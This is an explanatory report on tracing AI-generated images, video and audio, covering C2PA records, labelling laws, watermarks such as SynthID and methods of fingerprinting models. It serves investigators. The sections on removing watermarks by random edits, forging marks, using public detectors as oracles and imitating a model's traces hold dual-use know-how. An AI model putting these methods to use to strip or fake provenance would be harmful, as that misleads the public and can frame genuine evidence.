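A perceptual hash can do the same job without changing the video. The company stores the hash beside the manifest, and the tool searches for the closest match. Since 2025 the specification has included a common way for software to query these repositories.

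The recovered manifest won't match the TikTok file's exact data, because TikTok has re-encoded the file. The signature proves what the company recorded about the original, but only the watermark or perceptual hash links that original to the TikTok copy. C2PA calls these links "soft bindings" and forbids their use in place of the exact hash. If the repository returned the wrong manifest, its signature would still be genuine, so comparing the manifest's thumbnail with the TikTok copy is an important check.

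Young and colleagues favour using a watermark to recover the manifest, and think this can give high-confidence results when the company creates and signs the manifest in a secure environment. They rule out perceptual hashes for that purpose and suggest them mainly for manual investigation of high-risk cases. They leave open whether repositories should be centralised. For now, a reporter with an unmarked copy may have to try several companies' tools, and no tool can recover a manifest that the company never stored.

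### What the law makes files carry

Until recently, companies marked AI content largely by choice. By December 2026, the European Union, California, China and India all required a machine-readable mark by law, but their rules differ in how much an investigator can learn from it.

| Rules | In force since | Required mark | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by August | A machine-readable sign that audio, images, video or text are AI-generated or manipulated | No name or item number required |
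| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Provider's name, system and version, time and date, and a unique identifier in images, video and audio | Provider and item |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Metadata with the content's AI status, the provider's name or code, and a content number | Provider and item |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier, where technically feasible | The service used to make or alter it |

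None of these marks has to name the user. In California and China, a provider could still use the item number to look up the user's account if it stored the number with its customer records. The free detection tools that California requires may not disclose personal data found in a file, so a member of the public could learn the provider but not the customer.

The European law is the least specific about what a mark must contain, and a mark showing only that AI made the file could satisfy it. The accompanying voluntary code of practice goes further on technique. Its second draft, from March 2026, called for both secured metadata and a watermark, while keeping perceptual hashes and logs of generated content optional. If a company follows this approach with C2PA, its signing certificate will usually identify it, even though Article 50 does not require a name.

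California's law covers generators with more than a million monthly users and does not apply to text. A file from a smaller service may therefore lack the required details even if no one removed them.

China's rules also produce evidence about distribution. Platforms must check uploaded files for the required metadata and label AI content visibly. They must then add their own name or code and a content number to the file. In principle, an investigator could use a file downloaded from a Chinese platform to identify both the generator and a platform that carried it. A provider may omit the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep logs with information about that user for at least six months.

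In India, services that create or alter synthetic content may not let users remove or suppress the required metadata or identifier. The identifier must identify the service's computer system, so it comes closer to identifying the provider than the customer.

Mantzarlis observed in 2025 that regulators had mostly focused on the companies that make generators, while platforms decided what to do with other companies' AI content. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find in standard formats. It will also bar them from knowingly removing that data or its digital signature where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, manufacturers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must also give users the option of recording provenance when they take a picture.

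## Reading watermarks in images, audio and video

The TikTok copy of the mayor video has probably lost its signed record but may still have a watermark, because a watermark is part of the picture and sound. If a detector finds one, the reporter can usually learn which company's tool made or edited the clip, but a negative result is much less informative.

### How a learned watermark works

SynthID, Google's watermark, relies on two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished picture. The decoder gives any picture a score, which should be high only if the encoder has marked it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google DeepMind prepares the pair:

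1. The encoder marks a training picture, within a limit on how different the two versions may look.
2. A program alters marked and unmarked pictures at random, for example by cropping, compressing or rotating them.
3. The decoder scores the altered pictures.
4. Training adjusts both networks until marked pictures score high and unmarked ones score low, despite the alterations.
5. Engineers then run the decoder on many unmarked pictures and set the threshold for an acceptable false positive rate, such as one in 1,000.

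Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the detector miss more damaged marks. A stronger mark would survive more damage, but people might see it. To check for this, Google's staff compare marked and unmarked versions side by side and try to pick out the marked one. Google wants them to do little better than guessing.

A mark can also carry a message, called the payload. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partner companies, fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. The decoder detects the mark and reads the payload separately, so it can detect a mark even when the payload is too damaged to read. When Gowal and colleagues combined several edits at full strength, the decoder still detected 98% of marked pictures but read only 89% of the payload bits correctly, which leaves about 14 of the 136 bits wrong before any error correction.

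Other schemes use the message itself for detection. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, give every picture from a model the same 48-bit code. To test a suspicious picture, their software reads 48 bits from it and counts how many match. An unmarked picture should match about 24 by luck. If each of its bits is a fair coin toss, the chance that it matches at least τ of *k* bits is

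FPR(τ) = [C(*k*, τ) + C(*k*, τ + 1) + … + C(*k*, *k*)] / 2^*k*,

where C(*k*, τ) is the number of ways to choose τ bits out of *k*. With 48 bits, a threshold of 40 matches gives about 1.7 false positives per million pictures, and a threshold of 41 gives about 0.3. Fernandez and colleagues therefore use 41 when they want fewer than one in a million.

The coin-toss assumption is the weak point of this calculation. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits read from unmarked pictures were biased and tended to vary together, so they had to correct their software before the formula held. Gowal and colleagues think such bits usually don't behave like fair coins, and measure false positives on real pictures instead. Their approach is safer, but measuring a rate of one in a billion would take billions of pictures. Very small published rates are therefore usually calculated rather than measured,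 and an investigator should treat them as calculations.

### Marks built into the generator

Google adds its SynthID watermark after a model has finished a picture, but researchers have also built watermarks into the generation process. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They often work on a compressed version of the picture, which a final stage turns into pixels.

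In Stable Signature, Fernandez and colleagues retrain the image generator's last stage so that every picture it produces contains the 48-bit code. The retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor. Because no separate program adds the mark, nobody can remove it by switching one off.

Tree-Ring places a pattern of rings in the frequencies of the starting noise, and the generator then makes a picture from that noise as usual. To find the mark, an examiner runs the generation process in reverse to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. According to *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), the method needs no retraining, and only someone in control of the model can detect the mark. However, the mark can carry little information. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites evidence that Tree-Ring's patterns are hard to tell apart, so a company could use only a few.

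The PRC watermark, named after a cryptographic tool called a pseudorandom code, also uses the starting noise but hides the mark better. Each number in the noise is positive or negative, normally at random. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) use a secret key to choose signs that satisfy hidden mathematical relations but look random to anyone without the key. The detector estimates the starting noise and tests whether its signs satisfy more of these relations than chance would allow. The operator chooses a maximum false positive rate in advance, and Gunn and colleagues prove that the detector will not exceed it. They also prove that, with suitable settings, no efficient program without the key could tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. Their experiments used weaker settings than the proof requires, so they advise against relying on the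 scheme where secrecy is critical.

| Scheme | Where the mark goes | Message | What an examiner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | The finished picture | 136 bits | The decoder |
| Stable Signature | The generator's last stage | 48 bits | The matching extractor and code |
| Tree-Ring | The starting noise | None | The ring pattern and a way to run generation in reverse |
| PRC | The starting noise | 512 bits, or about 2,500 if nobody has attacked the picture | The secret key and a way to run generation in reverse |

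A mark built into one generator can identify that model, which is more than most public detectors offer. But someone checking a picture of unknown origin might have to run a different detector for every model and version. Gowal and colleagues give this as a main reason for marking pictures after generation, which lets one decoder check the output of all Google's models. The mark's payload can still distinguish between models or customers, so Google may be able to tell police more about a marked file than its public tool shows a reporter.

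### The public detectors of late 2026

Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026, after more than a year of limited access. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a way to check for content from Google's AI and its partners' tools. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) lists the partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and says Apple will follow "soon". Google says it has watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, along with 240,000 years of audio.

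Not every company that uses SynthID is listed as covered by its detector. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) includes ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, among the adopters that Google named in May. The detector's front page did not list ElevenLabs in October, so the detector may not recognise the company's watermark in a cloned voice.

The choice of tool matters even for files with a SynthID mark. Simons (2026) explains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Google's Gemini app recognises only the marks on Google's content, and OpenAI's verification page only those on OpenAI's. A reporter who asked Gemini about an OpenAI image could get a negative result even though the mark was intact. Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's original parent company, use their own systems, and Meta's watermark is called Content Seal.

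| Tool | Accepts | Covers content from | A positive result points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | A SynthID user, and in Google's sample result a named company |
| OpenAI's verification page | Images, audio | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Meta's detector | Images, video, audio | Meta | Meta |
| TikTok's detector | Images, video | ByteDance's tools, including CapCut and Dreamina | ByteDance's group of tools |

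None of these results identifies the exact model or the customer. The sample result on Google's portal attributes a file to "Google AI", but the portal's help page defines a positive result more loosely. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that such a result means a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. If the reporter learned only that from the portal, four companies would remain possible.

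Editing a real image with AI can also produce a positive result. If someone took a real photograph of the mayor and used a Google tool to brighten the background, the picture could have a genuine SynthID mark even though the mayor did accept the envelope. For video and audio, the portal identifies the segments where it found a signal, which can show that only part of a recording came from AI. SynthID marks each video frame and marks the soundtrack separately, so a real clip with a synthetic voice could test positive for sound alone. For still images, the help page describes only a yes-or-no result, although Simons recalls that Google had earlier promised to highlight the marked parts.

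Video from OpenAI has been harder to check because OpenAI's page does not accept video files. EBU describes journalists testing screenshots from clips instead. A positive result on a screenshot would be useful, but a negative one would mean little because taking the screenshot adds another round of processing.

### How well marks survive ordinary handling

The most detailed results for SynthID come from Google. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration, including crops, filters, compression, and added text and logos. They set the threshold so that the average false positive rate was 0.1%. With each alteration at its strongest, the decoder recognised 99.72% of marked pictures, compared with 83.37% for the best other method they tested.

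Those rates would make a positive result fairly strong evidence. On a stream where 1% of pictures have the mark, about 91% of the decoder's flags would be correct, compared with 48% for the AI detector in Jia and colleagues' example. But Google was testing its own product, and it used the partner version and still photographs. The portal's help page gives no accuracy rates, and it says that in very rare cases the detector finds a mark in content that never had one.

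Stable Signature held up less well, though its developers tested it at a much lower false positive rate. At a calculated rate of one in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected the watermark in 99% of unaltered images and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area. Detection fell to 65% when they combined a milder crop with a brightness change and JPEG compression. Reposted content usually goes through several such changes, so the 65% result is the most relevant to tracing.

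Independent tests of the deployed tools, including those by Rijsbosch and colleagues and by Indicator and WITNESS, have been smaller, and their results are mixed. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's tool missed some cropped images. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal, though it had designed the mark to survive common edits. Google's tests found a similar weakness in two watermarks published by Meta's researchers, Video Seal and Watermark Anything. At the strongest settings for crops, rotations and similar edits, the decoders recognised 52% and 76% of marked pictures. Content Seal may not work in the same way, but these results make the Reuters finding less surprising.

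Google's tool failed on EBU's photograph of a screen. Such a photograph can combine tilt, blur, glare and a second camera's processing. EBU reported only one example, which is too few to give a failure rate, but it is a reason to look for a better copy before trusting a negative result.

For the mayor video, the reporter should test the TikTok copy before the screen recording on X, because the recording went through extra display and compression that could weaken the watermark. Trimming doesn't remove the watermark from the remaining frames, and the fake banner covers only part of each frame. In Google's tests, the decoder could still recognise a single picture after text and logos were added.

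### Why no mark can resist every attacker

These tests involve edits that people make for ordinary reasons. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, ask what happens when someone sets out to remove a mark. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

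1. The attacker can judge whether a new version is as good a response to the original request as the marked one.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a long series of such changes can reach the whole range of good responses.

The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even the name of the watermark. The argument concerns the set of all pictures that would satisfy a request, such as "a mayor accepts an envelope of cash". Only a small share of them can count as marked, because otherwise the detector would flag too many unmarked pictures. The attacker starts at a marked picture and moves through the set by making random changes, rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the current picture no longer depends on the starting point, so it has no connection to the secret key. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than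 any other good picture. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, the mark has a 99.9% chance of being gone.

That is the ideal case. The simpler version of the theorem guarantees success only about half the time, because it assumes the random walk works well only from pictures of at least median quality. A fuller version comes closer to the ideal if the walk also works from poorer pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on two image watermarks, including Stable Signature. Before the attack, an unmarked picture had about a six-in-a-million chance of matching the Stable Signature code as well as the marked pictures did on average. After 100 accepted changes, that chance averaged about 6%, far too high to support an attribution. GPT-4 rated the altered pictures only slightly below the originals. Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary because the model that altered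 the pictures was not much weaker than the one that made them.

The first assumption has become easier to accept since 2023, as models have improved at judging images, but the second is harder to check. The number of attempts grows with how long the walk takes to lose its connection to the starting point, and the theorem does not give that time for a photograph or a ten-second video. An attack may therefore be possible in principle but still take too many attempts to be practical for most people.

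The attack also does not have to preserve the original picture. The result may show a different mayor's office and a different envelope, as long as it satisfies the request equally well. That would suit the man who ordered the fake, since any convincing version would do, but not someone who wanted to repost a famous clip unchanged. The theorem therefore does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only a defined set of changes, and Zhang and colleagues accept that these can help trace a particular image.

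Weak watermarks are useful because most people who spread a fake are not trying to hide its origin. The stranger who reposted the mayor video on Facebook shared it as TikTok supplied it. Gunn and colleagues also found that ten types of removal attack failed against the PRC watermark unless they noticeably damaged the picture. This suggests that a good watermark can be hard to remove, which is consistent with the theorem because a more patient attacker could still succeed.

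### Removal, forgery and public detectors

Forging a watermark is worse for attribution than removing one, because forgery adds false evidence while removal only takes evidence away. If the man removes the mark from the mayor video, the detector finds nothing and the reporter has to try other methods. If someone adds Google's mark to a genuine recording of a bribe, the detector may flag it as made or edited by AI. The mayor could then dismiss real evidence as fake, and the reporter might waste weeks asking Google about a customer who does not exist. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real.

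Forgery is a practical concern for some schemes. *Hidden in the Noise* explains that watermarks such as Tree-Ring can leave a consistent difference between marked and unmarked pictures. Someone who collects enough marked pictures may be able to imitate that difference, even without unmarked versions of the same pictures. Fernandez and colleagues warn that if their extractor leaked, attackers could put another user's code on an unmarked picture.

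Google tries to make each mark depend on its picture so that nobody can simply copy it to another. Gowal and colleagues suggest a second check. If the company keeps a compact description of everything its models generate, it can require a suspicious picture to both carry the watermark and match a stored description. A real photograph with a forged mark would fail the second check. However, storing and searching descriptions of billions of files is expensive, and false matches become more common as the collection grows.

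Public detectors can also help people remove or forge watermarks, by showing them whether each attempt worked and guiding the next one. Security researchers call a system used in this way an oracle. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. Google requires users of its portal to sign in, limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking. It also keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. These measures slow attackers but cannot exclude someone with many accounts.

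Keeping detectors private would protect watermarks better, but reporters and victims would then depend on companies to check files for them. Young and colleagues propose giving forensic investigators access to weaker signals that would confuse the public. This could help a newsroom check a badly compressed copy, if newsrooms qualified for access. Europe and California now require free detection tools by law, which makes complete secrecy difficult for large providers.

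### When the detector finds nothing

OpenAI acknowledges that its own tool can return a negative result for AI content that came from an older model or another company, or whose mark is too damaged to read. OpenAI adopted SynthID only in May 2026, so a search for that mark would miss images its tools made earlier. Google doesn't mark certain nearly uniform pictures and flat logos, even new ones, because the mark would be visible. According to Google's help page, "not detected" means the tool found no confident signal, so borderline cases get the same answer as files that never had a mark.

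Open-weight models leave the largest gap. Fernandez and colleagues note that anyone could switch off the watermark in the original open release of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, by disabling one line of code. Images generated this way never contained a watermark, so there was no need to remove one.

Building the mark into the model makes it harder to remove. When Fernandez and colleagues tried to retrain Stable Signature's last stage to remove the mark, visible flaws appeared in the images before the mark became unreadable. But an attacker who had the original unmarked version of that stage could erase the mark from pictures with little loss of quality. The protection is much weaker if the developer has ever released an unmarked version, and it doesn't cover the many unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

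An invented calculation shows how little a negative result may change. Suppose the reporter thinks there is a 50% chance that AI made the mayor video, and that the detector would find a mark in 30% of such AI clips. Ignoring the rare false positives, the chance that AI made the video after a negative result is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%.

If the detector could find a mark in 95% of AI clips, the same result would lower the chance to about 5%. No detector covers close to that share of the tools a forger could use, and people who plan to cause harm have a reason to choose a tool that doesn't add a mark.

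## Identifying the model from an unmarked file

If the mayor video has neither a signed record nor a readable watermark, the reporter can look for a model fingerprint, the accidental traces that a model leaves in its output. A match suggests which model the forger used, and therefore which provider to ask for records. If the model is open-weight, there may be no provider to ask. Matching fingerprints can also suggest that several fakes came from the same tool.

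### Why models leave traces

Many image generators end with a decoder that enlarges a small, compressed version of the picture to full size in several steps, a process known as upsampling. At each step the decoder fills in new pixels from their neighbours by the same learned rule, which makes pixels certain distances apart slightly more alike than they would be in a photograph. Nobody can see this, but it appears as a regular pattern when software separates the picture into coarse and fine detail. Because the rule stays the same, a portrait and a landscape from one model have much the same pattern.

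Researchers took the idea from camera forensics, where examiners average the noise in many photographs to identify one sensor. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marra and colleagues applied it in 2019 to generative adversarial networks, or GANs, the leading image generators before diffusion models. In the same year, Yu, Davis and Fritz trained a network that could tell apart GANs that differed only in their random training seed. Researchers later found that traces of a GAN's architecture survived retraining.

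In newer models, the decoder is one source of the traces. When Chen and colleagues decoded Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressed pictures with version 2.1's decoder, their method attributed all 24 sets of images to version 2.1. But the decoder can't explain all the traces. Playground v2 has the same architecture and decoder as Stable Diffusion XL, but its developers trained it from scratch. Its traces differed from Stable Diffusion XL's about as much as from those of the older Stable Diffusion models.

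Videos also contain traces that appear over time, because generators differ in how they fail to keep textures consistent from frame to frame. In *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found unnatural fluctuations in the background colours of clips from the generator Pika and conspicuous blocks in clips from ModelScope. In *SAGA*, Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly their network linked each frame of a video to the others. Averaged over many videos, the links formed a different pattern for each generator. These patterns show which frames the network compared, so they are only indirect evidence of what the generator did.

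### How a classifier names a model

Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, built a small classifier, RPA, that needs only the picture. It works like this:

1. The researchers gather 750 training pictures from each candidate model.
2. They cut every picture into squares of 64 × 64 pixels and label each square with the model that made it.
3. They train a neural network to give each square a score for every candidate.
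4. For a new picture, the software averages the scores of all its squares and names the candidate with the highest average.

RPA identified the correct generator for 98.9% of the test images in DRAGON, a collection in which 25 generators made images from the same captions. Its accuracy was 95.0% on OpenFake, which covers 27 open and commercial generators with varied prompts and image sizes. The best of four other methods scored 62.0% on DRAGON and 57.3% on OpenFake. About 85% of RPA's errors involved confusing models from the same family or neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion.

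RPA makes little use of what a picture shows. One square, 0.4% of a large picture, was enough for 92% accuracy on DRAGON. Shuffling blocks of 16 pixels within the squares, which destroys any recognisable object, still left accuracy far above chance. Removing the coarser half of the detail cut accuracy to 46.1%, while removing the finer half cut it to 13.8%. An examiner therefore needs a copy that still has its fine texture, which compression tends to discard first, but doesn't need reference pictures of the same subject.

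### Models outside the list

In these tests RPA was a closed-set method, which must choose among known models. It had no category for real pictures, so it assigned an unaltered photograph to a generator. An open-set method can also label the model unknown, usually when its best score is too low.

Livne and colleagues tested this by training RPA on 17 of OpenFake's generators and showing it pictures from the other ten, repeating the test with five random splits. They set the threshold so that RPA accepted 95% of pictures from known models. It rejected 99% of the pictures from Google's Imagen 4 and 69% of those from Midjourney 7, but only 13% from Grok 2 and 3% from DALL·E 3. It assigned nearly all the Grok 2 and DALL·E 3 pictures to the wrong model with high confidence. RPA also tended to accept pictures from fine-tuned versions of known models, although it usually attributed them to a closely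 related model.

Nobody can collect hundreds of pictures from every new model on the day it appears, so some researchers study how few are enough to identify a model's output. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, gathered 1.17 million synthetic images from 45 generators and trained their system, OmniDFA, on two thirds of the generators at a time. They then tested it on generators it had never seen, with ten example pictures from each. It identified the right generator 75.3% of the time among five and 53.5% among fifteen.

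A related approach, retrieval, compares the suspicious picture with a library of reference pictures and gives it the label of the closest one. In *Attribution as Retrieval*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) keep only the three lowest bits of each colour value, which hold tiny variations in brightness and very little of the scene. Their system, LIDA, learns to compare what remains. With ten references per generator, the closest match was correct for 54.0% of pictures from the GenImage collection and 62.3% from WildFake, compared with 11.1% and 9.1% for guessing.

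Accuracy varied widely between generators. On GenImage, LIDA correctly identified 98.5% of pictures from BigGAN, an older GAN, but only 13.1% of those from the diffusion model Wukong. When Wang and colleagues used only four categories (real, GAN, Midjourney and other diffusion models), average accuracy rose to 88.7%. An examiner may therefore be able to reliably identify the type of generator without knowing which model it was. Retrieval also lets the examiner inspect the matching references, which is useful when someone challenges the result.

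### Results for video

Kundu and colleagues at YouTube, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Riverside built SAGA, the best-scoring of these video systems. A ready-made image network converts each frame into numerical features, and a second network models relationships within frames and then between them. The researchers first trained the second network to tell real from generated video, for which labelled examples are plentiful. They then trained it to identify the generator, using 0.5% of the source-labelled clips. SAGA's mean accuracy was 94.99% across 19 generators from two public collections.

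Much of SAGA's accuracy came from the choice of training examples. Accuracy fell to 70.31% when training didn't focus on the pairs of clips that are easiest to confuse. When SAGA can't tell two similar models apart, it can give a broader answer, such as which team developed the generator.

Cheng and colleagues identify a clip's source without training a classifier for each set of generators. They extract fine residues from the frames, measure how these change over time and search for the nearest reference clip. Their abstract gives a Rank-1 accuracy of 20.5% on the GenVidBench collection, meaning that the closest match had the right source for 20.5% of clips. But their list of contributions presents 20.5% as the improvement over other methods, and the results for one setting average 32.8% across real video and eight generators, so the 20.5% may be that improvement, not the accuracy itself.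 In the same setting, the method correctly identified 56.3% of the clips from the generator it recognised best but only 8.5% of the real videos, which is below the 11.1% expected from guessing.

### Why the scores differ so widely

| Test | Candidates | Examples from each | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPA on DRAGON images | 25 | 750 | 98.9% | 4% |
| RPA on OpenFake images | 27 | 750 | 95.0% | 3.7% |
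| RPA adapted to GenImage | 9 | 10 | 72% | 11.1% |
| LIDA on GenImage | 9 | 10 | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| OmniDFA, unseen generators | 5 | 10 | 75.3% | 20% |
| OmniDFA, unseen generators | 15 | 10 | 53.5% | 6.7% |
| SAGA on video | 19 | 0.5% of labelled clips | 95.0% | about 5% |

The number of candidate generators explains part of the spread. OmniDFA lost 22 points when that number grew from five to fifteen and the number of examples stayed the same. Training data matters at least as much. RPA trained on hundreds of pictures from each model it later had to recognise. When it had only eight per model, its accuracy on DRAGON was about 64%.

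Some high scores may also reflect how a dataset was assembled. If one generator's pictures are all large and another's are all small, a classifier can separate them by size without learning anything about the models. Livne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of their signal comes from a model's parameters and how much from settings such as the number of generation steps.

*Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*, a November 2026 study by TokenRhythm, measured this effect with a classifier for six video models. The classifier used the files' packaging, such as container fields and data rates, and its accuracy fell from 83.9% on raw files to 45.3% after re-encoding. Deleting provenance data from the raw files lowered accuracy only slightly, to 83.3%, but moving the video into a clean container lowered it to 77.5%. Providers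 can change the packaging without changing the model, and platforms replace it on upload, so accuracy on raw files is a poor guide to accuracy on reposted clips.

The same study tested SAGA on the six commercial models. Its copy of SAGA reached 87.1% on the original benchmark, short of the 95% that TokenRhythm had required of a faithful reproduction. On re-encoded commercial clips, the copy scored 0.453 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false attributions and gives every model equal weight. Tuning raised this to 0.538, and the best simpler classifier reached 0.613. The imperfect copy may account for some of the drop, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a benchmark score applies to current commercial video.

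### The limit on any method

Even a perfect classifier can fail if two models produce similar output. Suppose models A and B are equally likely to have made a picture. For each possible picture *x*, let P(*x*) be the probability that A produces it and Q(*x*) the probability that B does. The total variation distance between the models is

D = ½ × the sum over all *x* of |P(*x*) − Q(*x*)|.

D is 0 if the two models produce every picture equally often and 1 if their outputs never overlap. The best possible rule is to name whichever model is more likely to produce the picture in question. Its accuracy is

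½ × the sum over all *x* of max(P(*x*), Q(*x*)) = ½ + D/2,

because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. If D is 0.3, the best accuracy from one picture is 0.5 + 0.15, or 65%. More training data or a larger network can't improve on that.

Compression can lower the limit on accuracy or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it. An examiner with the original file could always compress it and apply whatever rule works on compressed copies.

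Nobody knows D for real generators, but a classifier's test accuracy gives a lower bound. On eight open image models, RPA separated pairs with 99.5% accuracy on average, which implies an average D of at least about 0.99 for unprocessed images. The limit is therefore more likely to matter for closely related models and degraded copies of images. Low accuracy doesn't show that D is small, since a better classifier might separate the same pair.

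Several independent items from the same model allow higher accuracy. Suppose a certain trace appears in 65% of A's pictures and 35% of B's, and is the only difference between them. D is then 0.3. An examiner who checks several pictures and goes with the majority will be right this often:

| Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 9 | 83% |
| 25 | 94% |

Chance variations tend to cancel out across many pictures, while the difference between the models remains. Frames from one clip help less than separate clips because the frames share a scene, a prompt and usually the same compression.

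### Tracing a set of outputs to a model family

Chen and colleagues apply this idea in LineagePrint, which attributes a set of pictures instead of a single one. An investigator might use it on the AI pictures posted by one account in an influence campaign. It works as follows:

1. An existing AI-image detector turns pictures from each registered model into lists of numbers, called features.
2. The software finds the combinations of features that differ most between models and least within each model.
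3. It averages these combinations over the suspicious set.
4. It subtracts the average for a pool of other generated pictures that went through the same compression and resizing.
5. It names the registered model with the nearest average, or reports an unknown model if the set is too far from all of them.

The researchers tested LineagePrint with 12 registered models, 29 unseen ones and ten kinds of processing. They measured AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random set of pictures from an unseen model as less familiar than a random set from a registered one. LineagePrint scored 0.63 with one picture per set and 0.89 with eight, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 66% of the unseen sets as unfamiliar and wrongly flagged 2% of the registered ones.

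Those error rates depend on knowing how the pictures were processed. When the pool and the calibration sets contained unprocessed images, false alarms rose to 35%. The eight pictures also have to come from one model. When two of them came from another generator, false alarms rose to about 26%, which is a problem if the account's owner uses several tools.

LineagePrint can sometimes trace a modified model to its base model. It identified the right base in 551 of 576 sets for lightly modified versions and blends of Stable Diffusion models, but in only 1 of 360 for models heavily fine-tuned towards a style such as anime or photorealism. A forger who wants a convincing image of a mayor has good reason to choose a photorealistic fine-tune, so the method may fail in the cases where investigators most need it.

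An examiner who has copies of the candidate models can also test them directly. To choose a model family, *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) passes a suspicious picture through each family's compression stage and decoder, since a picture usually changes less when its own family's decoder rebuilds it. It then adds noise to the compressed picture and measures how well each model in the chosen family predicts that noise. The true source should make the smallest errors. With 24 candidates in six families, and pictures from outside sources mixed in, the method was right 89.11% of the time. It suits open-weight models, because companies rarely release the parts it needs from their closed ones.

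LineagePrint also works on speech, using features from a network built to detect synthetic voices. Chen and colleagues tested it on sets of 16 recordings from ASVspoof 2021, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. LineagePrint separated unseen speech generators from registered ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the best alternative. The test included five audio codecs and a telephone line, which makes it relevant to fraud calls. But it covered only one collection, and a victim with a single cloned voice message doesn't have 16 recordings.

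### Recompression, updates and imitation

Training on damaged pictures can offset much of the harm from recompression. Livne and colleagues retrained RPA with compressed, blurred and resized copies, which lowered its accuracy on clean DRAGON pictures only from 98.9% to 98.0%. The retrained version relied on coarser detail, and with the finer half removed it was still right 83.3% of the time, up from 13.8% before retraining. However, each training picture had at most one kind of damage, while a reposted picture has usually gone through several.

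*Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* tested the best classifier for re-encoded clips, without retraining, on clips in worse condition. The classifier's macro-F1 score of 0.613 fell by 0.058 on clips with somewhat stronger compression and by 0.188 on clips shrunk to 480 lines and heavily compressed. The mayor video has probably been through something closer to the second treatment, so an examiner should put the reference clips through the same platform as the suspicious one.

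A model update can make the references out of date. In TokenRhythm's tests, classifiers could usually tell versions of ByteDance's Seedance apart, so clips from an old version may be poor references for a new one. A change of settings can also make attribution fail. When Chen and colleagues had Stable Diffusion XL produce pictures 512 pixels wide, LineagePrint no longer attributed any of the sets to that model. Adding references made at the new size solved this problem for relatives of two other models.

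Updating the classifier is quick once someone has the new samples. Livne and colleagues added ten generators to a version of RPA that could recognise 17 by retraining only its last layer for about two minutes. The retrained version recognised the new generators with 85.1% accuracy, while accuracy on the old ones fell from 95.8% to 93.3%.

Imitation is a more serious threat, because it can direct suspicion at the wrong company. Livne and colleagues transferred the fine texture of one generator's pictures to real photographs, plain grey images and pictures from other generators. As they strengthened the texture, RPA increasingly attributed the images to that generator. They meant the experiment to show where the trace lies, but it also suggests that someone could make a genuine photograph look like a particular model's work. They did not test RPA against people deliberately trying to deceive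 it, so its accuracy on ordinary pictures does not show how accurate it would be on forgeries.

### What passive attribution can establish

TokenRhythm tested whether accidental traces could prove that a reseller had supplied a cheaper model than the customer ordered. It re-encoded every clip the same way, then trained a separate classifier for each of the 45 pairs of ten video models. The median AUROC was 0.929 for pairs from different companies and 0.966 for pairs of Seedance versions. Traces in the picture can therefore help rule out models when the examiner has matching references from a short list of candidates.

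Price tiers of the same version were much harder to tell apart. Classifiers for Wan 3.0 and Wan 3.0 Prime did little better than guessing, at 0.508 and 0.551. For Grok Imagine 1.5 and its Lite version, one classifier identified half of the 60 Lite clips without falsely flagging any of the 60 others. In tests of whether a classifier could recognise clips from models outside its list, the best AUROC was 0.623.

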